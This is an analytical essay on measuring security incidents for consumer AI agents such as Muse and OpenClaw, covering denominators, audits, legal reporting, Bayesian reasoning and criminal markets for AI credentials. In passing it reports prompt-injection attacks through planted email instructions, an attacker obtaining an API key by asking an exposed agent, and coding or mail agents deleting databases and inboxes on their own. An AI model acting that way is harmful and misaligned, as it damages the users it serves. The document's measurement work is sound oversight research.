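In 336 of the 487 records, a generative AI agent itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm. The largest single source is Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realized harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). The share would also rise if Rehberger published less, even if the agents had not changed.

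Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Of its 336 records, 59 involve fully autonomous agents and 83 involve simple assistants. Harm occurred in 54% of the autonomous-agent records and 8% of the assistant records. But 76 of the assistant records are researchers' findings, compared with 26 of the autonomous-agent records, so the gap doesn't show that autonomy makes agents about seven times as dangerous. The compilers warn against reading any of their figures as a failure rate, and they disclose that their employer sells agent security products.

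Older databases cover AI in general and draw heavily on the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many cases involving large companies in the English-speaking world. Even the choice of what to count as one case can change the trend completely. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched two databases for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it:

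| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated cases described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |

The jump in the second row comes from two entries. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The same harm therefore rose threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or at least five-thousandfold over the same two years, depending on how it is counted.

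A count of incidents can rise because people report more, because they use the technology more, or because each use has become more harmful. Mengesha and colleagues argue that only separate estimates can tell these causes apart. Early crime statistics had the same problem. When France published the first national court statistics in the early 19th century, Alphonse de Candolle pointed out that factors other than crime affected them (Buil-Gil, Trajtenberg and Aebi, *Measuring Cybercrime and Cyberdeviance in Surveys*, 2025).

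### What to count as an incident

The numerator of the rate should include only confirmed security incidents. A user's report that a message from Muse showed a stranger's bank balance is worth investigating, but it isn't an incident until someone confirms that the balance was real. Unconfirmed cases should go on a separate list, because otherwise a company could lower its rate by never finishing an investigation.

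Removing duplicates correctly is hard because one attack can have many victims. If one malicious email makes 5,000 agents leak data, the registry would give the campaign one record. That is sensible for a catalog of methods, but a rate should count 5,000 incidents because its denominator is the number of agents. The number of campaigns is worth publishing too, because the rate doesn't show whether ten thefts were by one criminal or ten, and a company could stop all ten with one fix if they were by the same criminal.

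Incidents should also be dated by when the harm happened. An outsider got into Muse's test machines about four months before the launch, but Meta only disclosed this in November. If those had been customers' machines, a count by disclosure date would have recorded the break-in about half a year late and might have made a quiet autumn look bad.

Whoever keeps the count should grade incidents by severity, because a single total could obscure one emptied savings account among a few hundred misfiled emails. Three grades would probably be enough: harm that the user could reverse, a lasting loss of money or data, and a loss that is very large or endangers someone. Keeping the boundaries between grades the same every year matters more than exactly where they fall. Incidents with and without an attacker need separate totals, particularly since Wang and colleagues found that most reported harm involved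 no attacker.

Sorting cases this way takes evidence that many reports lack. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, proposes what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Its list includes the following:

- the messages between the user and the agent, and the text the model was working from
- the contents of the agent's memory, with every change to it
- where outside data came from
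- which tools the agent could use and which ones it did use
- how much freedom it was supposed to have and how much it had in practice
- whose identity and permissions it used for each action

With such a record, an investigator could tell a planted instruction from a mistake, but the record would also contain much of the user's private life. The paper suggests that published reports replace free text with fixed categories broad enough that nobody can recognize the victim. It also warns that attackers who know what the reports cover may design attacks that don't show up in them, or attack a company to make it disclose confidential information. EU law requires logs from certain AI systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker plants a false memory and waits longer than that to use it.

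### What to divide by

Each of the obvious denominators answers a slightly different question:

| Denominator | What the rate shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The share of people who have an incident | Someone who joined yesterday counts as much as someone who joined a year ago |
| Agent-months | The risk of using one agent for a month | Someone has to decide when an idle agent is in use |
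| Connected accounts | The risk for each mailbox, card or other account | A bank account counts the same as a music subscription |
| Tasks | The risk of asking an agent to do one thing | Providers may define a task differently, and agents also act without a request |

Agent-months are the best basis for a headline figure. If three million agents are in use for a whole quarter and another million for one month of it, the total is 10 million agent-months. The measure accounts for people joining and leaving, and an outsider can understand it. An agent that reads mail on its own should count as in use even if its owner hasn't typed anything for weeks, because a hostile email can still reach it. Idle agents that still hold somebody's passwords belong in a separate column.

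The choice can reverse a trend. In this invented example, an agent becomes more popular over a year and its owners also give it more to do:

| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per month | 100 | 300 | Tripled |
| Agents in use | 1 million | 4 million | Quadrupled |
| Incidents per 10,000 agent-months | 1 | 0.75 | Down 25% |
| Tasks per agent per month | 30 | 60 | Doubled |
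| Incidents per million tasks | 3.3 | 1.25 | Down 62.5% |

The number of incidents can triple even as an agent becomes safer, if its use grows faster than the incidents do. A bank needs the total to staff its fraud department, but the rate per agent-month is more useful to somebody deciding whether to connect a mailbox. A wave would appear as a rise in that rate.

Something similar seems to have happened with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which a chatbot handled suicidal thoughts or self-harm badly rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which people sought help with these problems rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's data to every company's chatbot. Allowing for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% chance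 that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, a 10% chance that it had risen, and a 31% chance that the change was too small to classify as either.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the incident rate for advanced AI as a whole by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage. It found that incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. This is not strong evidence against a wave, because the incident index combines news reports and lawsuits with account bans and companies' reports of illegal content. A company that spends more on catching abuse will ban more accounts, even if abuse is falling. The index also covers chatbots and image generators, so it is a poor measure of incidents caused by agents.

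How far the ratio fell depends on which two series are used. Publicly reported incidents divided by companies' spending on AI models fell by 91% over two years. OpenAI's moderation actions divided by ChatGPT messages fell by only 12.5%, but over just one year. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their conclusion directional. I'd trust the direction more than the size, but I wouldn't rely much on either for Muse or OpenClaw.

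### Two infection rates from older platforms

Microsoft and Google have both published the kind of figure that agents lack. Microsoft's was "computers cleaned per mille", or CCM. Windows regularly ran a free tool that looked for common malicious programs and removed them, and Microsoft calculated:

CCM = computers cleaned ÷ computers that ran the tool × 1,000

If the tool ran on 50,000 computers in a country and cleaned 200 of them, the CCM was 4. Both counts came from the same machines, and nobody had to notice or report an infection.

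Even so, the rate could mislead. The worldwide CCM roughly tripled in a single quarter at the end of 2013, mainly because Microsoft had updated the tool to detect Rotbrow, a program that was already on a great many computers. Microsoft also published an encounter rate, which included malware that security software had blocked. In mid-2013 about 17% of computers encountered malware in a quarter, while the tool cleaned about 0.6%. An agent company could likewise publish one rate for attempted attacks and one for incidents, so that readers could see whether defenses were still working.

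Google reported that in 2018, 0.08% of Android devices that installed apps only from its own store had a potentially harmful app, compared with 0.68% of those that also used other sources. A single average would have hidden that difference. For agents, the useful splits are probably between company-run and self-hosted agents, and between OpenClaw owners who install add-ons and those who don't.

Google also changed a definition that year. It began to count click fraud, in which an app secretly clicks on advertisements, as harmful. This raised the harmful share of installations from its store, but Google calculated that the share would have fallen by 31% without the new category. Publishing the trend under both definitions for at least a year is good practice for anyone who makes such a change.

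Neither figure measured actual harm, since an infected computer's owner might lose nothing. Both also came from the company whose product was being examined, but they were still far better than a collection of news stories.

### Finding incidents that nobody reports

Microsoft's tool worked because malware leaves a recognizable file. A hijacked agent may leave only an email it sent or a purchase it made. Often only the user can tell whether that was wanted, and many users won't check. If users report 10% of incidents one year and 20% the next, perhaps because a documentary frightened them, the published rate doubles even though the danger hasn't changed. If the share reported stayed constant, the published rate would be too low in both years but would still show the trend correctly.

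The most direct remedy is a random audit of company-run agents. It could work like this:

1. The provider draws agent-months at random from all those in use and asks the users for permission.
2. An outside reviewer reads what each agent received and did, and looks for actions that no request explains.
3. The reviewer asks the user whether those actions were wanted and whether they cost anything.
4. A second reviewer, who can't see the first one's conclusions, repeats part of the work.
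5. The provider mixes some invented incidents into the logs. The share that the reviewers find is an estimate of how many real ones they would catch.

The last step matters most because it lets researchers put a number on a result of "we found nothing." But the invented incidents may be easier to find than a clever attacker's work, and people who refuse permission may differ from those who agree. With Meta's planned Confidential VM, researchers would need the user's cooperation because Meta itself couldn't read the logs.

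OpenClaw has no central logs. Owners could volunteer theirs, but those who keep tidy logs are probably not the ones who leave a control panel open with a weak password, so the volunteered logs would probably understate the incident rate.

**Decoy accounts** would measure how often attackers send planted instructions and how often agents obey them, without harming anyone. A researcher could connect agents to fake mailboxes, leave the addresses where spammers collect them and count the planted instructions that arrive. This could supply the missing figure for email, whose plausible range currently spans a factor of about 1,000. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the range exceeds a factor of 100, and they classified the trend in cyberattacks as unknowable from public data, partly because failed attacks go unreported. But a decoy account has no real contacts or history,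 so it would miss attacks that spread through a victim's contacts.

**Bank disputes** offer a better record of stolen money. Muse's single-use card numbers should let Meta and its payment partners separate the agent's payments from the user's own. They could then publish the number of disputes per 10,000 agent payments. This figure would include disputes about late parcels and exclude thefts of private data, and banks may reject some theft claims by treating the payments as authorized. But disputes would provide a large amount of data every month, which no other source can be relied on to do.

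**Insurance claims** are less useful for now. According to Trout and colleagues, most agent risk falls under existing policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so an insurer may pay for an agent's mistake without recording that an agent was involved. They propose that insurers pool their incident data under common definitions, but they are writing mainly about businesses, and few people will file a claim over a wrongly booked hotel. They also suggest a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. That would help explain how incidents happen, but NASA says its reports can't show how often they happen.

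**Victim surveys** could reach OpenClaw owners and people who don't trust Meta, but their loss estimates have often been unreliable. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how a few answers can determine a national estimate. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion to the estimated US total. In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the result. Such errors don't cancel out, because people can overstate a loss without limit but can't report a loss below zero.

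Surveys can also overcount rare events. Suppose 6 in 10,000 users had an incident last month, and 1% of the rest wrongly believe they did. A survey of 10,000 users would find about 6 real victims and 100 mistaken ones, and a larger survey would find them in the same proportion. Victims may also be more likely to respond. If half of them respond but only a tenth of other users do, incidents will look nearly five times as common as they are, even with no mistaken reports.

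Surveyors can reduce these errors by asking for a receipt or an agent's log, calling back everyone who reports an incident, and publishing the median loss alongside the average. The US Survey of Consumer Finances adds extra wealthy households to its main sample because they hold so much of the money, then adjusts its results for the extra households. An agent survey or audit could do the same with users who let their agents spend freely.

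Two incomplete lists of incidents can sometimes be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose log reviewers find 40 incidents in a group of agents, bank records show 30, and 10 are on both lists. The bank records include 10 of the reviewers' 40, or a quarter. If they also include a quarter of all incidents, the total is about 120, twice the 60 on the two lists combined. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. However, the method requires the lists to be independent, and large thefts are more likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low. The registry's 115 duplicates can't be used this way because its sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random.

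### What an audit that finds nothing would prove

If Meta let outsiders audit 10,000 randomly chosen agent-months and they found no incidents, the audit would support a weaker claim than the likely headline that Muse is safe.

Let *r* be the true incident rate, *d* the share of incidents that the reviewers can detect, and *n* the number of agent-months they examine. If incidents occur independently, then:

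chance of finding nothing = (1 − d × r)^n

The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. At any higher rate, the audit would have found at least one incident more than 95% of the time. Solving for *r* gives a convenient approximation:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

With perfect detection, that is 3 in 10,000. If the reviewers detect only half of incidents, it doubles to 6 in 10,000. With 10 million agents in use, an audit that finds no incidents would therefore be compatible with anywhere from zero to 6,000 victims a month.

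| Agent-months audited, with no incidents found | Share detectable | Upper bound per 10,000 agent-months | Most victims per month among 10 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 3 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 6 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 60 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.6 | 600 |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.06 | 60 |

The third row is worrying because if most attacks leave nothing that a reviewer would recognize, even a large audit can rule out very little. If 10 out of 10 million users fall victim each month, reviewers who catch half of the attacks in the records they examine would need to examine about six million agent-months to have a good chance of finding even one victim. No human team could do that, but an AI reviewer might, if someone first measured what share of attacks it misses.

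The formula also assumes that incidents come at a steady pace, so an audit can't predict a mass attack the following month. Examining 1,000 agent-months every month is therefore better than examining 10,000 once a year. The bound also applies only to the product and period audited. A clean result for Muse in October would be no evidence about OpenClaw, and little evidence about Muse after a major update.

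### What companies must report by law

The most promising legal source is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Since September 11, 2026, it has required makers of digital products sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the website that takes the reports. Its *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains an actively exploited vulnerability as a flaw that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting. A company must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller account within 72 hours, and a final report later.

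These rules will produce some evidence of real attacks, but three things stand between them and an incident rate.

First, many agents may fall outside the act. Under European Commission guidance quoted in Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026), software that runs remotely and is "merely accessed by the user" isn't a covered product on that basis alone. An app on the user's device is covered, along with any cloud service from the same company that the app needs to function. Muse has such apps, so Meta probably has to report on them and perhaps on the virtual machines behind them. Instinct works by text and telephone and has no app, so it may well not be covered. Free software is covered only if somebody supplies it commercially. Organizations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use will have to report from December 11, 2027, according to Help Net Security's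 *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). OpenClaw, the agent that criminals are known to have targeted most, may produce no reports until then, if ever.

Second, the act counts an incident as severe if it *could* compromise important data or run malicious code, so a report needn't involve actual harm. Some harm may go unreported, because a company has to report only what it becomes aware of. That means having "a reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A provider that looks harder for incidents will therefore file more reports and may seem less safe. It's also unclear how the rules treat an agent's own mistakes. Companies have to say whether they suspect a malicious act, which suggests that accidents can qualify, but an agent deleting the wrong emails is arguably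 not a security failure.

Third, little of this will reach the public in a usable form. The reports go to national response teams and ENISA. They must describe severity and impact, but the act doesn't specifically require the number of victims or of agents in use. ENISA has to write a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028, but it doesn't have to give agents their own category. The act also allows voluntary reports of lesser incidents and near misses, but ENISA's website doesn't yet accept them.

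Other laws fill few of the gaps:

| Law | What triggers a report | Why it won't give an agent incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm | A mail assistant probably isn't high-risk, and the main high-risk rules have slipped to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | It applies to the model's provider, and nobody has to publish the reports |
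| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | They cover a handful of developers and require no public disclosure |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on whether harm occurs, not on whether a system is compromised. An attacker could control an agent for a month without triggering the duty if this didn't cause serious enough harm. The Cyber Resilience Act might cover that case but could miss a user's $300 loss if it came from an agent's error rather than an attack. Adding the two sets of reports together would count some events twice and miss others.

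Regulators could come close to measuring the rate if they asked each provider for two more numbers every quarter, its agent-months and its confirmed incidents by grade, and checked a random sample. Until they do, the act's most useful provision may be the requirement that companies tell affected users about an exploited flaw or severe incident. A survey can ask people whether they received such a notice and what they lost. They are much more likely to answer that correctly than to know whether a stranger once gave instructions to their agent.

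## What results would tell a wave from hype

Even if every provider published its incident rate, people could still argue about whether a rise amounted to a wave. Agreeing on a threshold before the rates are published would help, because afterwards each side will be tempted to pick one that supports its view.

### Three predictions that could fail

None of the three views comes with figures, and nobody can refute a prediction that has no figures or deadline. These versions are proposals, and supporters of each view might well choose other numbers:

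- People who expect a wave would predict that attacks on OpenClaw or one of the large company-run agents will pass the test below by the end of 2028.
- People who think the warnings are overstated would predict that, through 2028, fewer than one agent in 100,000 will suffer a serious attack in an average month.
- People who worry more about agents' own mistakes would predict that incidents with no attacker will cause more than half of users' financial losses in both 2027 and 2028.

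The prediction about mistakes could come true alongside either of the two predictions about attacks. Those two could also both be wrong if the attack rate is high but steady.

### A numerical test of a wave

For any one agent, a wave of attacks would have to meet all four of these conditions. The thresholds are also proposals.

| Part of the test | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Size of the rise | Serious attacks per agent-month reach three times their average for the first half of 2027, and at least 1 per 100,000 |
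| Duration | The rate stays that high for two quarters in a row |
| Minimum severity | Only lasting losses of money or data count, or anything worse |
| Share with an attacker | Attackers cause at least a quarter of all serious incidents |

A doubling would be too low a threshold, because better reporting alone could double the published rate. Small counts can also rise by chance. If the danger hasn't changed and eight attacks fall at random into two equal periods, at least six will land in the later one about one time in seven. With 40 attacks, the chance of 30 or more landing in the later period is about one in 900. This is partly why the minimum is 1 per 100,000, or about 30 serious attacks a quarter for an agent with a million users.

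The two-quarter rule keeps a single brief incident from counting as a wave, even a worm that emptied 50,000 accounts in a day and never returned. Willison could fairly claim that as the disaster he predicted, and sceptics would have to account for it, but it wouldn't be a sustained rise. The rule also delays the result, which could come no earlier than the end of 2027 if counting began in January.

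The severity rule excludes misfiled emails and refunded purchases, which could otherwise make up most of the count. It includes stolen private data because the theft can't be undone.

The attackers' share of incidents is the hardest threshold to choose. A threshold of half would miss too much. Among the cases of real harm that Wang and colleagues collected, ten involved an attacker and 62 didn't, so if attacks tripled and accidents stayed the same, attackers would still cause only about a third of the total. But if both tripled, the most likely explanation would be that people were giving their agents more to do. The attackers' share would stay at 14%, and the increase would rightly fail the test.

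### What each view expects

| What to observe | If a wave of attacks is coming | If the warnings are overstated | If mistakes do most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses per agent-month | Rise quickly, mostly through theft | Stay flat or fall | Come mostly from errors and change slowly |
| Share of serious incidents with an attacker | Rises above a quarter | No clear prediction | Stays below half |
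| One exploit harming thousands at once | Happens more than once | Rare, and banks or providers reverse most of the harm | Possible, but less costly than everyday errors |
| Delay between disclosure and exploitation | Shrinks to days, for a growing share of flaws | Attackers never use most flaws | No prediction |
| Criminal trade in agent credentials | Buyers pay extra for an agent with a mailbox and a card | Buyers mostly want cheap use of AI models | No prediction |
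| Bank and insurer losses | Theft claims rise faster for agents' payments than for ordinary ones | Theft claims rise no faster for agents | Most disputes concern purchases that an agent got wrong |

Losses per agent-month and the attacker's share would best distinguish the views, but nobody has measured either. The nearest case to a mass exploit so far is the tampered release of Cline, which reached thousands of systems, according to Krebs on Security. The last three rows have more evidence.

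### What criminals want from stolen AI accounts

Criminals already trade in AI accounts, and most of them seem to want free use of the models rather than the owner's mailbox.

Much of the supply comes from infostealers, programs that copy passwords and login tokens from an infected computer. In February, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks them, found that one had copied a victim's OpenClaw files, including the gateway token, a private key and the agent's memory. The malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018, according to The Hacker News (2026). It had no feature for OpenClaw and had copied files that looked likely to contain secrets. Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon write modules specifically for agents.

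That forecast has partly come true. Google reported in September that some infostealers now look for the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain unencrypted API keys (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). The average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during the year, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Kasada, a security vendor, reports that sales of paid AI accounts on the markets it monitors rose from six a day to 3,845 in the first quarter of 2026. Because the starting number was so small, a few busy new sellers could explain most of that increase.

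*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that resellers offer AI access at discounts of up to 90%, and the account's owner gets the bill. One software architect was charged $25,000. An attacker found an exposed agent dashboard belonging to METR, asked the agent for its API key and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits at about $600,000. This was a security incident involving a hijacked agent, but the victim was a research organization rather than a consumer.

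These thefts weaken one of the sceptics' arguments, because a thief can use a stolen API key or sell it for cryptocurrency without the money mule that stealing from a bank account requires. OpenClaw's owners are more exposed to key theft than Muse's, because many keep an API key on their own machine.

Other evidence suggests that thieves don't need agents to get at people's mail. Okta, which sells login software, examined data that criminals had copied from 5,871 infected machines and released in August:

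| What Okta found | Amount |
|---|---|
| Machines with Google login tokens | 4,144 |
| Machines with Anthropic login tokens | 404 |
| Anthropic tokens that hadn't expired | 164 of 561 |
| Working API keys for four AI services | 24 |

A Google token can cover all of Google's services, so a criminal who has one may be able to open the mailbox directly. Criminals had ten times as many machines with a Google token as with a Claude login, and they had little reason to go through an agent.

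Buyers can also get help finding the best victims, a task that Herley considered one of the main obstacles to cybercrime. One market sells infostealer data with AI-written descriptions of each computer's owner, according to Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026). It offered data from a computer in a defense contractor's household, including access to the family's bank accounts, for $9. Hudson Rock, which found the market, hasn't confirmed any sales. If $9 is a realistic price, buyers must expect most such data to earn them very little.

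The price of agent accounts would be a good test of the wave forecast. If a ChatGPT login with a working Dot attached sold for much more than the same plan without one, buyers would be paying for the agent's access to the mailbox and the card. Listings that mention which accounts an agent can reach would also suggest that buyers want this access.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI agents, within days of its discovery and used it to build a botnet, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* (2026). Darktrace, a security vendor, reports that attackers broke into a vulnerable cloud system less than 120 seconds after it went online. That time isn't counted from the flaw's publication, so it mainly shows how constantly attackers scan the internet.

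Neither case involves a consumer agent. Short delays between a flaw's publication and its exploitation are also misleading, because they leave out the flaws that nobody exploited. Suppose developers publish 200 flaws and attackers use two of them, both within three days. The average delay is at most three days, even though attackers never used 99% of the flaws.

A better measure is the share of flaws that attackers use within, say, 30 days. The 225 advisories that OpenClaw published on September 11 would make a good sample, since they all became public at once and many owners were presumably slow to update. If attackers used 20 of them within a month, that would be strong evidence for a wave. If they used none, that would support Florêncio and Herley's account of why most weaknesses go unexploited.

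### What banks and insurers would see

A wave of thefts should eventually cost banks and insurers money, so they have good reason to count them. But their losses depend on what they agree to cover, and insurers are changing their coverage.

In January, ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, released general liability exclusions for harm caused by generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now promise to cover security failures caused by AI, but they often cap the amount, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence on AI risk, thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they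 are adding it.

Insurers' payments could fall while harm rises if insurance covers a smaller share of losses. If losses doubled from $10 million to $20 million and the insured share dropped from 60% to 25%, payments would fall from $6 million to $5 million.

Claims data are especially likely to miss agents' own mistakes. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorized access, which may not occur when an agent misuses access its owner gave it. In April, a coding agent used valid credentials to delete the databases and backups of a company called PocketOS, a loss that a policy written for intruders might not cover.

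Insurers could have a reason for the exclusions other than expecting a wave. Artzt and deVadoss explain in *Agentic AI and the law* that insurance works when losses are mostly independent. One AI failure could hit thousands of customers at once. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. An insurer might reasonably exclude a disaster like that even if it thought the chance was tiny.

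Counts of bank refunds can also miss incidents, because issuers may treat an agent's purchase as authorized. Disputes are a better guide, but fraud may be rising everywhere, so researchers should compare disputes over agents' payments with disputes over the same customers' ordinary payments. The FBI recorded $893 million in US losses from AI-enabled fraud last year, but that category covers far more than hijacked agents, so the total could double without any attacks on Muse.

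### How much a quiet year should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone thinks a wave is 50% likely. She thinks a quiet year, with few reported thefts, is 20% likely if a wave is coming and 80% likely if it isn't. These numbers are illustrative.

She can picture 200 equally likely futures, half of them with a wave. The coming year is quiet in 20 of the futures with a wave and 80 of those without. If the year does turn out quiet, 20 of the 100 futures that remain contain a wave, so her belief falls from 50% to 20%. Written as Bayes' rule:

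P(wave | quiet) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Now suppose that many victims never find out what happened, so a quiet year is 50% likely even if a wave is coming. The year is quiet in 50 of the futures with a wave and, as before, in 80 of the others. The chance of a wave after a quiet year is then 50 out of 130, or 38%, so she learns much less from the same quiet year.

A second quiet year would lower her belief to 28% if the two years were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because whatever hid the thefts in the first year would probably still hide them in the second.

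Poor detection weakens the evidence from a year with many confirmed thefts less than the evidence from a year with few. A year with many would raise her belief from 50% to 80% if detection were good, and to 71% if it were poor.

The conclusion also depends on how likely someone thought a wave was beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure of a wave would still be 69% sure after a quiet year with good detection, and 85% sure with poor detection. Forecasters and sceptics can therefore both reason correctly from the same quiet 2027 and still disagree, though better detection would bring them closer together.

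She should change her belief according to how much more likely the evidence is in one case than in the other. If it is equally likely in both, she should stay at 50%, however alarming it sounds.

### Evidence that would look much the same either way

The number of published flaws is poor evidence of a wave, because OpenClaw would keep publishing them either way. Researchers keep looking for flaws, and some earn money by it. A rising count may even mean that developers are fixing more. The number of exposed machines shows how many owners were careless, but it would be high whether or not anyone had robbed them.

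Viral stories are poor evidence for telling a wave from hype because there are so many users. If something bizarre happens to one in a million Muse users each day, the roughly 2.5 million daily users will produce two or three such stories a day. The inbox that OpenClaw deleted got attention partly because its owner works on AI safety, which has nothing to do with how common such accidents are.

Vendor surveys mostly measure worry. In Darktrace's surveys, the share of security staff who felt unprepared for AI-driven threats fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, but that doesn't show that attacks fell.

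Criminals' conversations aren't much better as evidence. Mentions of AI agents, prompt injection and a common standard for connecting agents to tools rose by 67% on 16 underground forums between February and August, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). But criminals talk about new technology as everyone else does, and Rapid7, another security vendor, describes their AI market as heavily exposed to hype. The counts can also be unreliable. Flashpoint reported more than 1.5 billion criminal discussions of AI in its review of 2025, with a peak of about 6 million in December. Twelve months at that peak would total only 72 million, so the two figures can't be counts of the same thing.

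One campaign in the forum research is more relevant to agents. Criminals set up about 7,600 fake GitHub projects to spread malware, and disguised more than 800 of them as AI skills or connectors. Those were real attempts to infect people who add such extensions to their agents, though the number of victims isn't known.

Incident databases can mislead by putting different crimes under one heading. In August, Anthropic warned that infostealers were copying Claude users' login sessions so that criminals could use up the allowance those users had paid for. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) lists this as an AI incident. The theft did real harm, but nobody had tricked an agent, and the same method could have been used to steal access to an account unrelated to AI, such as a music subscription.

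### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

A real surge in cyberattacks is the easiest evidence to mistake for the predicted wave. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use autonomous AI tools. The tools look for systems open to the internet and try weak passwords, and free tools such as Artex appeared this year, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers didn't use new flaws or known ones that their victims had failed to patch.

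The FBI has issued a similar warning about campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, seen since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Amazon found that attackers had used Artex for about a month to steal API keys from exposed AI applications, then paid for further thefts with those keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

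In these cases, criminals attacked organizations with their own agents rather than hijacking consumers' agents. The surge still shows that attacks have become easier to carry out, which is slight evidence for a wave.

Japan has the best numbers. Its privacy regulator released these figures for data breaches reported by companies, as given in Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*:

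| Period (2026) | Reports |
|---|---|
| April to June | Fewer than 200 a month |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| October 1 to 16 | 830 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. The number of companies in Japan can't have changed much in that time, so the raw count works almost as a rate, unlike the count for a product that gains millions of users in a few months. By the standards proposed above, the rise is large enough for a wave but hasn't yet lasted long enough. Some of the rise may come from several companies reporting the same break-in at a shared cloud provider. AI's role is also uncertain. *Double Trouble*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

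Britain's annual figures show how much the trend depends on the period chosen. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to about August 2025, according to TechRepublic's *'A Call to Arms' as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). In the year to August 2026, 337 reported attacks needed the NCSC's support, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, incidents fell by about a fifth just before the surge began.

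The surge could still reach some consumers. An OpenClaw control panel on a rented server, with a one-letter password, is the kind of target these tools look for, and it may give access to a mailbox login and an API key. If the tools are now targeting OpenClaw, decoy panels like James Brine's, which recorded little in May and June, should have recorded much more activity since September. A count of break-ins on those decoys would be better evidence about consumer agents than Japan's 830 reports.
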